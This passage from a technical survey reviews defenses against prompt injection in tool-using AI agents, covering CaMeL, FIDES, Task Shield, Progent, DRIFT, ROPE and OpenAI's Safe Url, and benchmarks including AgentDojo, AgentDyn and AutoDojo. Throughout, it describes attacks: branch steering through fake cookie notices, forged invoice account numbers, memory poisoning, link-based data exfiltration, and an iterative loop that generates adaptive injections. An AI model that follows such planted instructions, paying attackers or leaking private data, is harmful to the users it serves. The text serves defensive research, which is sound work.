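Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally need to see the result of each click before choosing the next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote every step in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best models.

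A plan with many branches gives attackers a new target. Most plans for web browsing include a step that closes any cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the model that read the screen directed the click there, which took the agent to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The agent followed its plan exactly, so control-flow integrity was intact. A policy can't easily prevent this, because a click, unlike a payment, has no fixed meaning. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's code and having a second model check each click, but they also devised attacks that get past both defenses.

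*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a defense that checks an agent's web requests and some of its tool calls. With approved maps of a website, it can distinguish between different operations on that site. It can't yet judge the meaning of free-form text. In situations the planner didn't anticipate, the agent may also have permissions meant for another part of the task. The paper suggests training planners specifically for this work instead of listing more and more contingencies in their prompts.

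Information-flow control is also available to developers. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was available in its Agent Framework, where it automatically labels all content and carries the labels through tool calls. Microsoft has also described prototypes based on its GitHub Copilot command-line tool. One of Microsoft's examples is the GitHub attack in which a public problem report led a coding agent to reveal private data. A policy on who may read the data would prevent the agent from publishing anything from the private project, however ordinary the report looked.

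### False details and wrong summaries

If a forger changes the account number on the plumber's invoice, CaMeL still runs the program the user wanted and pays the forger, unless a policy blocks the payment. The strict policy would block it, but would also block payment of an honest invoice, because both account numbers come from an outside email and the records show only where a number came from, not whether it is correct.

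CaMeL relies on the user at this point, and its designers say that prompt injection attacks are "not fully solved." Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and people who are constantly asked for approval tend to start agreeing to everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about policies. Saving payees would reduce the number of approval requests, but the first invoice from a new plumber would still require one.

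A wrong summary is harder to stop because it may involve no suspicious action. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One of the emails could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and FIDES would send it because the recipient and the decision to send are both trusted. They say a stricter policy could require the text to be trusted too. But the labeling rules always mark a summary of outside emails as untrusted, so that policy would block correct summaries as well as wrong ones.

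If the agent shows the summary only to the user, there may be no check, because Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential by default. That default is reasonable for a recipe, but less reasonable for a summary that contains a false total or an instruction to call a fraudulent phone number.

### Wrong labels and poisoned memory

Costa and colleagues assume that labels come with the data or that software can infer them. For example, they suggest taking an email's permitted readers from its recipient list, although someone may have shared the email more widely. They also mention that a system could relabel a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier clears it. This would let the agent do more, but an attack that fooled the classifier would be treated as fully trusted text. They warn against weakening the guarantees in this way.

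Even correct labels don't help if an attacker controls a trusted source, such as a supplier's email account. Chang and colleagues conclude that insider attacks and mislabeled sources still require a classifier's judgment, so information-flow control doesn't entirely remove the need for detection.

An agent that saves untrusted text to memory may later treat it as trusted. Willison's first example of a useful assistant adds the action items from an email to the user's to-do list. A dual-LLM agent can do this safely, because adding items is a fixed action and the items are only data. But if the user says a week later, "Do everything on my list," the agent may read a stranger's request as the user's own note. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used the assistant's long-term memory in a similar way.

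The designs suggest a partial solution. In the formal model behind FIDES, anything a tool writes to storage keeps the label of the data that went into it. A to-do item created from an outside email would therefore still be labeled untrusted a week later, if the real to-do application stored the label with the text. Multi-CaMeL applies the same principle between agents by keeping each value's record attached when one agent passes the value to another. Many applications have nowhere to store such a label, and the protection ends as soon as one of them drops it.

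### When the plan has to come from the content

A planner that can't read the email can't write a program for "Do whatever this email asks." This limitation follows from the guarantee, because if the content could add actions to the plan, an attacker's content could too. Foerster and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and FIDES. It also affects many ordinary requests in which only part of the plan depends on the content, such as OpenAI's example of a user who wanted research on the day's emails. A planner working in advance would never have submitted an employee's details to the attacker's fake compliance system, but it also couldn't have followed a genuine email to a source that the user didn't know about.

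One answer is to let untrusted content influence only which action is chosen from a short list. FIDES can have the quarantined model decide whether an email calls for scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message, and the planner then acts on that choice. This covers many routine emails. An attacker can still trick the quarantined model into choosing the wrong action, so the list should contain only actions that the user wouldn't mind an outsider triggering.

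Kolluri and colleagues offer a broader answer in Prudentia, an agent built on FIDES. Its planner knows the policies and can ask the user to endorse a piece of text, which makes the text trusted. Suppose an email contains ten chores that each require a consequential action. FIDES would have to open the email, which would make its context untrusted, and then ask for approval ten times. Prudentia asks once whether the user trusts the email and then does all ten chores. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. These figures come from runs without attacks and assume the user always says yes.

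Endorsement gives users back a decision that only they can make, but it applies to the whole text. A user who endorses the plumber's email so that the agent can pay the invoice also endorses the request for a bank statement, and the agent no longer has a reason to treat the two differently. If the user had approved each action separately, they could have refused to send the statement. Users could also endorse hidden text without seeing it, such as the invisible instructions in the skill file.

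## Checking each action before it runs

Paying the plumber's bill and sending a bank statement are separate tool calls, so software that checks each call can allow one and refuse the other, even if both requests came from the same email. The software doesn't need to find the sentence that led to the call.

Checking a tool call before it runs requires a standard to judge it by. Researchers have tried using the user's goal, a list of permissions, a plan made in advance, and where each detail in the call came from.

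### Does the action serve the user's goal?

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether an instruction helps the user rather than whether it is harmful. In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara, and the menu's footer contains a request for instructions and costs for every dish. The request looks harmless, but following it would spend the user's money on work they didn't ask for.

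Task Shield has a language model list the instructions in each message. Those from the user become the goals. The model then compares each proposed tool call, and each instruction in a tool output, with every goal. It gives instruction *e* a score *s*(*e*, *t*) between 0 and 1 for how much it contributes to goal *t*, and software adds up the scores:

*S*(*e*) = Σₜ *s*(*e*, *t*).

Task Shield rejects the instruction only if the total is 0. It blocks a rejected tool call and tells the agent to reconsider. If a rejected instruction came from a tool output, the agent still receives it with a warning.

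On AgentDojo, the strongest of three static attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o agent and 2.1% of the time against one with Task Shield. Clean utility rose from 69.1% to 73.2%. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 2.2%, and clean utility stayed at 68.0%.

Some of this protection came from reading the content. In the Slack tasks, again with GPT-4o-mini, checking only the tool calls cut the attack success rate from 57.1% to 7.6%. Checking only the tool outputs cut it to 4.8%, and checking both cut it to 1.0%.

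The zero threshold is lenient because any positive score passes. An attacker might earn one by describing the bank statement as proof of funds for the payment. Paying a forged account also serves the goal "pay this invoice" just as well as paying the real one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target the checking model itself, and that checking every reply and tool output requires extra model calls.

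### Permissions for tools and their details

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use written rules that ordinary software can enforce. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. In simplified form, a policy for paying the plumber might be:

```
allow search_emails when sender = "plumber@example.com"
allow send_money when recipient = "12345678" and amount <= 180
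```

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request. The request doesn't include the account number, so the policy may allow only the search. After the agent reads the email, the model can propose adding the payment rule.

An attacker's text could influence that proposal, so Progent checks every change. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

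*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that it allows nothing new. A solver, which is a program that can prove such relations between logical rules, makes this decision without a language model. Any expansion needs approval from the user or from a setting that the user chose earlier.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. On ASB, another agent benchmark, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

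To imitate a careless user, Shi, He and colleagues approved every expansion automatically when they measured the 1.0% and 3.9% figures. Automatic approval removes the solver's protection, so the results mostly reflect how well GPT-4o writes narrow policies. That protection would matter more with a weaker policy writer or a more persuasive attacker.

Progent's protection also depends on its rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that malicious tool results may lead the update step to loosen those policies. Progent can't stop an attack that stays within its permissions, such as one that persuades the agent to prefer a certain product.

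### A plan that can change

DRIFT (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a plan instead of a set of permissions. A model reads the user's request before the agent reads anything else, then lists the tool calls the task should need and the details each should contain. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, an injected request for a flight from London to New York uses the expected tool but fails the check because its details don't match the plan.

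When the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT allows the new tool call if it only reads data. If the tool changes data or affects someone else, a model checks whether the call fits the user's intent, and DRIFT asks the user when it doesn't. Before each tool output enters the agent's memory, a separate model, the isolator, removes instructions that conflict with the user's request. This also covers attacks that don't require a tool call, such as an instruction to recommend a particular hotel.

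Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a GPT-4o-mini agent on AgentDojo:

| Defense | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan that can change | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan that can change, with isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator alone | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

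A fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the agent completed a third fewer tasks, and the drop was largest on tasks that needed three or more tool calls. Letting the plan change recovered most of the lost task completions but let more attacks through. The isolator then stopped most of those attacks, so the full system relies partly on a model's ability to recognize conflicting instructions in text. DRIFT used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

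### Where a detail came from

A planner that hasn't read an email may have to guess its contents. In an example from *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to summarize a document that Lily shared by email and send her the summary. DRIFT's planner guessed Lily's address, then refused the real one because it didn't match the guess.

ROPE lets the agent change its steps but checks the origin of each sensitive detail, such as a payee or a web address. Before the task starts, a model that never reads tool outputs reads the user's request and chooses a rule for each of these details.

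| What the rule accepts | Example |
|---|---|
| Values in the user's request | A recipient the user typed |
| Values in the request or from a source it names | An account number in an email from the plumber's verified address |
| Values in the request or the user's own records | An account the user has paid before |
| Particular values fixed in advance from the request | The one project the user asked to delete |
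| File paths outside password and system folders | A place to save a download |
| Anything | The wording of an email |

Irreversible actions, such as deleting a project, are forbidden by default. The model can permit one only by restricting it to a target taken from the request.

When the agent proposes a call, software compares the value *v* with the texts that the rule accepts:

accepted values = {*v* : *v* appears whole in an accepted text}.

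"Whole" matters because an attacker could otherwise use part of a trusted name. If a trusted text mentions notevil.com, ROPE still refuses evil.com.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that if a value appears only in text an attacker could write, ROPE keeps it out of every detail that it checks by origin. The proof assumes that the email service and other platforms report origins truthfully, that the user's records stay free of outside values, and that the list of sensitive details is complete. Rewording an attack can change what the agent tries to do, but not ROPE's decision about a particular value.

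Suppose the user says, "Pay the invoice the plumber emailed me." ROPE can accept an account number from the plumber's verified address and refuse one from a forger who only copied the plumber's name. A strict rule against all outside account numbers would refuse both. But if a criminal has broken into the plumber's email account and sends a forged number from it, ROPE will accept that number.

ROPE may also let the agent send the bank statement to the plumber, because the plumber's address comes from a source the user named. Task Shield would probably block that action but allow a payment to the forger. Checking where a detail came from therefore protects against different mistakes than checking an action's purpose.

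On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%, while clean utility fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the rules in these tests. With Gemini 3 Flash choosing them, attacks succeeded 5.8% of the time. Forbidding the rule-choosing model to loosen any default rule cut the attack success rate to zero with every model tested, but clean utility was then at most 18.3% with the cheaper models.

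Across four agent models and two benchmarks, 51 static attacks got past ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user. Another 21 put harmful content in a message to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link sent to a colleague the user had named. In the other 7, the user had let a sensitive detail depend entirely on text that an attacker could write.

ROPE also refused legitimate tasks for that last reason. One user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which had no verified author, so ROPE would have refused the number whether it was genuine or forged.

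### Information that leaves through a link

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis, an older technique from computer security, to decide which actions need a check. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In OpenAI's compliance-system example, the email was the source and the ability to submit data to an outside address was the sink. An email assistant has to read email, so the developer has to control the sink.

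Opening a link can leak private data, even when the agent does it only to read the page. The agent sends the full web address to the site, and an attacker can get the agent to put private information in that address. *Silent Egress* (2026) found that agents could leak data this way through automatic link previews while giving the user a harmless-looking answer. A defense that always allows reading would miss this leak if it counted opening a link as reading.

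OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, is meant to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a separate program collects public web addresses without access to any user's conversations. If the exact address the agent is about to open is already in that collection, it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another way or shows the user a warning.

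OpenAI decided not to rely on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere, and a strict list would produce too many warnings. Safe Url still interrupts some harmless requests. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, a link to a car search service reveals that the user lives in London, which the user may be happy to share. Some site owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, so ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites.

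The check doesn't show that a page is trustworthy or free of injections. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who had reported such leaks since 2023 calls the method a significant improvement but says small amounts of information can still escape. The check also protects only the products that use it, and some of OpenAI's apps once lacked it.

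OpenAI doesn't report how often Safe Url stops a leak. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model accessed directly through OpenAI's API often leaked data. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't say which safeguard accounted for the difference.

Simpler restrictions are possible. Willison reports that Anthropic closed one leak by stopping its page-fetching tool from following links inside the pages it fetched. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode limits outgoing requests more broadly.

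### Click, pay, forward and install

Fixed rules work best when the harmful part of an action is a short value that software can compare with something trusted. Ma, Li and colleagues describe paying, sending and sharing as often irreversible, so checking before the action matters more than checking after it.

| Action | What a fixed rule can check | What needs judgment | Can the user undo it? | When to ask |
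|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Whether the exact address is already public | What a button on the page will do | Closing the page doesn't recover data already sent | The address is new, or the click will submit something |
| Pay | The payee and the amount | Whether the user owes the money | Sometimes, through a bank or card company, but rarely with cryptocurrency | The payee is new, the account has changed, or the amount is unusual |
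| Forward | The recipient and who may read the file | Whether the content suits the recipient | Rarely, once someone has read or copied it | The recipient is new or the file is private |
| Install | The package, its version and its source | Whether an unfamiliar package is necessary and safe | Removing it doesn't reverse what its code has done | The package isn't on an approved list |

Clicks on a screen are the hardest actions to control with rules. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types inside the user's browser. The same kind of click can open a menu or confirm a purchase, and Progent doesn't cover such actions. Shi and colleagues suggest limiting clicks to a certain part of the screen, but a safe and a dangerous button may be side by side. A rule can use more information if it is applied to the request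 that the browser is about to send.

A list of saved payees protects payments better than a spending limit does. Most limits would have allowed the fake $3 Python license that Zscaler found, but its seller would not have been on the list. When a payee isn't on the list, the agent should ask the user and show the account number and where the agent found it, because "Pay the plumber $180?" looks the same whether the bill is genuine or forged.

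Forwarding rules can check a message's recipient much more easily than its content. The phishing link that got past ROPE went to the person the user had chosen. An agent can reduce the risk by saving the message as a draft. This is slower, but the user can read the draft and delete it before anything irreversible happens.

A developer can restrict installations to packages that a project already uses and have the agent ask the user about any others. The user may not recognize the package's name either, so the developer can also run the installation in a sandbox with no passwords and limited network access. ROPE's rule on file paths is narrower. It can keep a download out of a folder of login keys, but it can't check whether the downloaded program is safe.

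### Whether people read confirmation prompts

All of these defenses leave some decisions to the user, and there is little evidence on how well users make them. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking, and CaMeL's designers have the same concern. This is plausible, but neither group provides measurements of how people respond to an agent's prompts.

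Published tests usually assume how carefully people will review proposed rules. In one of Progent's settings, a reviewer modeled on the researchers' assumptions about a security-conscious user removed inappropriate rules, and no attacks succeeded. In the default setting, software approved everything, and attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 1.0% of the time. The small difference doesn't show that careless approval is safe, because the policy writer had usually avoided proposing a dangerous expansion of permissions.

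In DRIFT's tests, Li and colleagues treated every request for the user's approval as refused. Real users would approve some of these requests, which would let the agent finish more tasks but might also let more attacks succeed. DRIFT's 1.4% attack success rate therefore excludes any attacks that would succeed because a user approved a bad action.

Asking users for approval less often should help if it leaves them more attention for the decisions that matter. With Progent, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. However, these updates give the agent a new permission after it has read something, so a user who approves them by habit gives up the main protection.

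### Questions that let an attacker answer

An agent may also ask the user for missing information, such as which account to pay from. This prevents mistakes, but the reply may include text the user didn't write. The user might copy the answer from an email that contains an injection, or an attacker might alter the reply if another program passes it along.

Sehwag, Shan and colleagues tested this in *ASPI* (2026) with 728 scenarios based on AgentDojo. They removed one necessary detail from each user request so that the agent would have to ask for it. A simulated user supplied the detail, and the researchers added the attacker's request to the reply. For comparison, they gave the agent the complete request and put the attack in an ordinary tool output.

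| Model | Attack success, ordinary tool output | Attack success, reply to the agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both cases. For several other models, an attack in the reply worked about as well as one in the user's original message. These models had apparently learned to resist attacks in tool outputs but not in answers they had requested.

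The effect of requiring a model to ask a question first varied by model. When Sehwag and colleagues kept the attack in an ordinary tool output, this requirement raised the attack success rate by 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points for the Gemini models, made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and lowered the rate for DeepSeek V3.2 and two Qwen models. Putting the attack in the reply to the question was more dangerous.

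Filtering the text of replies helped only somewhat, reducing the attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash from 35.7% to 27.0%. Restricting the available tools reduced it to 23.9%. The filter had to preserve the useful answer, and the restriction had to leave the tools the task needed.

A developer can avoid much of this by limiting what a reply may contain. A yes-or-no button has no room for an instruction, and a field for an account number can reject any other input. Sehwag and colleagues tested written replies, so their results don't show how much such limits would help. The account number entered could also be the wrong one, so the agent should still check the payment before making it.

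## Measuring defenses with fixed and adaptive benchmarks

Researchers have tested most agent defenses on the same few benchmarks, usually with attack texts written before the defense existed. Before trusting a good score, a developer needs to know how much of it comes from the defense and how much from the test cases.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (2024) was one of the first benchmarks for attacks on agents with tools. Each test case has one tool output, which contains a planted request that would either harm the user directly or steal private data. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent finishes the user's task, so a defense that deleted every tool output would get a perfect score.

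AgentDojo, which appeared three months later, has the agent carry out the whole task in a simulated inbox, bank, travel agency or Slack workspace, where its tool calls change the stored data. A short program then checks that data to determine, for example, whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have a language model judge the outcome, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They paired each of the 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same application, which gave 629 attack cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark now has more than 900.

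AgentDojo's standard attack is a message that claims to come from the user and tells the agent to do something else first. Getting the user's name wrong in this message can halve the attack's success rate, even when the agent has no defense. In 2024, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time when it used the right names for the user and the model, but 23.2% of the time when it used the wrong name for the user.

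Debenedetti and colleagues expected researchers to extend AgentDojo with new attacks aimed at each new defense, not to use it as a fixed test. Ma and colleagues point out that most later papers have instead used the attack texts supplied with the benchmark.

### A simple defense with near-perfect scores

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tried a very simple defense on four public benchmarks. An ordinary language model, which they call the Sanitizer, reads the user's request and each tool output, then rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injection. These are their results with GPT-4o:

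| Benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, Sanitizer | Clean utility, no defense | Clean utility, Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench (conversational tasks, with attacks added) | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent, plain requests | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agent Security Bench (ASB) | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

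The last row falls slightly short of the perfect security that Bhagwatkar and colleagues report on all four benchmarks. They attribute the gap to some of ASB's attack tools being harmless. The Sanitizer leaves requests for those tools alone, but ASB counts any use of them as a successful attack.

A second model, the Minimizer, removes unnecessary private details from each tool call before the harness runs it. On AgentDojo, the Minimizer alone let 18.2% of attacks succeed, and adding it to the Sanitizer cut clean utility to 58.4%.

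The researchers conclude that the benchmarks are too easy, and they found faults in three of them. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite text that the agent needs. One replaces the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent can't pay the bill even if it resists the attack. Some of AgentDojo's checks are too rigid. In a Slack task, the agent has to send someone a summary, and it fails if the recipient gets more than one new message, even when one is the right summary. Correcting such faults raised an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

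ASB's fault is more serious. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hasn't chosen them. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let an undefended agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%. Most of the apparent vulnerability came from the test, so Progent's improvement on ASB from 70.3% to 3.9% is hard to interpret.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using results from InjecAgent and ASB and instead use a corrected AgentDojo with stronger attacks. This advice seems right for comparing whole defenses. Researchers can still use InjecAgent to find a specific weakness, such as Prompt Guard 2's failure to catch plain requests, because that finding doesn't depend on utility.

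In tests by the Sanitizer's developers, a series of increasingly sophisticated attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks succeeded 30.0% of the time against the Sanitizer and 75.5% of the time against PromptArmor.

### Tasks that an agent can't plan in advance

The user tasks are also too predictable, a problem that better attacks would not fix. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Paying a bill, for example, always means reading a file and then sending money. A defense that holds the agent to its first plan therefore causes few tasks to fail. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first, so a defense can have the agent ignore every instruction in the content it reads with little effect on task completion.

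AgentDyn has 60 user tasks involving shopping, GitHub and daily life, and combines them with 28 attacker goals to make 560 attack cases. Its tasks take an average of 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to adjust its plan and follow at least one instruction it finds while doing the task.

AgentDyn places attacks only where an outsider could plausibly put them. AgentDojo puts one injection in the main text of a website belonging to Dora, a harmless character, so it is unclear whether Dora wrote the request herself. AgentDyn puts the equivalent injection in an advertising banner.

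The difference between the benchmarks is clearest for a simple defense called a tool filter, in which the model chooses the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted text. In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, a GPT-4o agent completed 73.1% of clean AgentDojo tasks with this filter and 83.0% without it. On AgentDyn, Li and colleagues found that the same kind of filter cut GPT-4o's completion rate on clean tasks from 53.3% to 8.3%. The filter had removed tools that seemed unnecessary at first but the agent needed later.

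With CaMeL, none of the four models completed any tasks, though no attacks succeeded either. With Protect AI's filter, no model completed more than 1.7% of clean tasks. With Prompt Guard 2, GPT-4o completed 60.0% of clean tasks but only 20.8% of tasks under attack, because the software discarded the entire tool output whenever the filter found an injection, including information the agent needed. Li and colleagues thought Meta-SecAlign came closest to being usable. It completed 55.0% of clean tasks, and 9.0% of attacks against it succeeded.

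Hao Li, the lead author, also led the work on PIGuard and DRIFT, both of which did badly, so these poor results are not an attempt to make rival work look bad. However, agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking. This made the tests easier to run but removed a safeguard that real products have. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest models.

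A benchmark should also include risky actions that the agent is supposed to take. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that manage computer networks, using three small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without a defense, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. A rule that blocked all configuration changes cut this to 5%, better than any of the prompt-based defenses, but it also blocked every change the organization had approved. A check against the official approval record allowed all the approved changes and none of the 240 attacks. If the test had left out the approved changes, the blocking rule would have looked almost as good as the check. The check works only if attackers can't alter the approval record.

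### Attack types that benchmarks leave out

Each benchmark also covers only some kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues applied their nine dimensions, each with two categories, to nine benchmarks. Pairing categories from different dimensions gives 144 combinations, and the benchmarks together leave 19 of these (13%) untested. Most of the untested combinations pair two less common categories, and they make up 15 of the 36 such pairs.

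A benchmark can have many cases but little variety. LLMail-Inject, for example, contains 208,095 different attack texts from a public competition, but they cover only four scenarios. Most benchmarks concentrate on visible, unconditional attacks that are written in plain language, appear in one piece and don't target the agent's memory.

Chang and colleagues rewrote the attacks in 40 AgentDojo cases to be conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content. None of the original attacks had succeeded against any of the defenses they tried. The table shows the results for the rewritten attacks, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent in every row except the last.

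| Defense | Rewritten attacks that succeeded | Share of all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 17.5% |
| MELON | 8 | 20% |
| PromptArmor | 3 | 7.5% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3 | 7.5% |
| CaMeL | 1 | 2.5% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, used as the agent | 7 | 17.5% |

MELON gave no measurable protection here, probably because a conditional injection may do nothing in its masked run. PromptArmor and the DeBERTa filter stopped the same number of attacks, but the agent completed 90% of the user tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with the DeBERTa filter. With CaMeL, it completed 27.5%. The samples are small, so a difference of one or two attacks means little.

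### AutoDojo: attacks that adapt to the defense

A fixed attack text can't test a defense against an attacker who notices a failure and tries something else. AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues released in June 2026, keeps the tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn but generates new injections for each combination of agent and defense.

The simulated attacker knows the broad kinds of defense that exist but not which one the agent uses, and it learns only how often each text works. Because different users may ask an agent to read the same text, AutoDojo scores an injection *x* on a set *C* of user requests:

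*S*(*x*) = number of requests in *C* for which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The search then works as follows:

1. AutoDojo tests some existing attack texts and ranks them by score.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best attempts and suggests why some worked and others failed.
3. The model writes one new injection. It may improve the best attempt, combine two, or switch to a different style, such as an ordinary paragraph or a record that resembles the data around it.
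4. AutoDojo plants the new text, runs the defended agent on every request in the set, and adds the score to the ranking.
5. After six rounds of steps 2 to 4, AutoDojo returns the new injection with the highest score.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses on 389 AgentDojo cases. They left out the office tasks because the agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's, which would have given the search little useful feedback. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0% for PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% for DataFilter. It rose only from 2.6% to 6.4% for DRIFT and fell slightly for Progent and ROPE.

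In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The static attack addresses the agent directly and orders a payment, and PIGuard deletes nearly all of it. The adaptive version looks like part of the bill, with a small fee, a new account number and a notice that payment is due. It gives no direct order, so PIGuard passes it unchanged and the agent pays the attacker. Here, as in some other cases, the injection replaces the real charges. This probably makes the attack easier, because the agent has no genuine bill to compare it with.

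Adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded less often than static ones. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defense, for example, adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time and static attacks 58.6%. This happened because AutoDojo had to return a new text even if an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so the adaptive figures understate the risk.

A longer search would also find somewhat better attacks. Against PIGuard, the success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Surprisingly, giving the attacking model PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure lowered the success rate to 23.4%. The attacking model became better at getting text past the filter but worse at persuading the agent.

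With the same number of trials, AutoDojo beat or matched four earlier adaptive attacks on every defense except DRIFT. Against DataFilter, the best earlier attack succeeded 5.7% of the time. Testing a defense with only one adaptive method can therefore still be very misleading.

### Why open-ended requests are harder to protect

Ma and colleagues also divided the results by how much the user left unspecified. The table shows the success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

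| Defense | Action-open | Param-open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| Protect AI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| ROPE | 8.3% | 4.6% | 3.1% |

The three filters let 46% to 54% of attacks succeed on action-open tasks, where a planted request can be mistaken for another item on the user's to-do list.

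Progent, DRIFT and ROPE stay below 11% in every category because they don't depend on the attacker's wording. For many action-open requests, Progent and DRIFT initially permit only tools that read data, so a planted payment request fails however it is phrased. ROPE usually rejects the attacker's account number because it can't trace the number to the user.

The same restrictions can block a genuine item on the list. This hardly affects AgentDojo scores, because only 4 of the 57 user tasks in AutoDojo's test are action-open, and a defense that failed all four would lose only 7 points of clean utility. In AgentDyn, 12 of the 60 tasks are action-open, and many of the others require steps that the user didn't mention. For example, a request to change a password to a particular word is fully specified, but the agent may first have to fetch a one-time code from the user's email.

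The small number of tasks also makes the action-open figures imprecise. The 54.2% for PIGuard is 13 successful attacks out of 24, and all 24 used the same four requests. Three of the four requests came from Slack, which has no fully specified tasks, so some of the gap between categories may be due to differences between applications. Banking is the only application with all three categories. There, adaptive attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 66.7% of action-open cases, 23.2% of param-open cases and 13.9% of fully specified ones, which supports the general pattern.

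Attack success rates exceeded the 11% ceiling in some tests. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash as the agent, attacks on AgentDojo's action-open tasks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Progent. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn's action-open tasks, attacks succeeded 15.8% of the time against Progent, 14.0% against DRIFT and 3.5% against ROPE. The filters still did worse than all three, with attack success rates of 26.3% to 58.8%.

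### Security compared with utility

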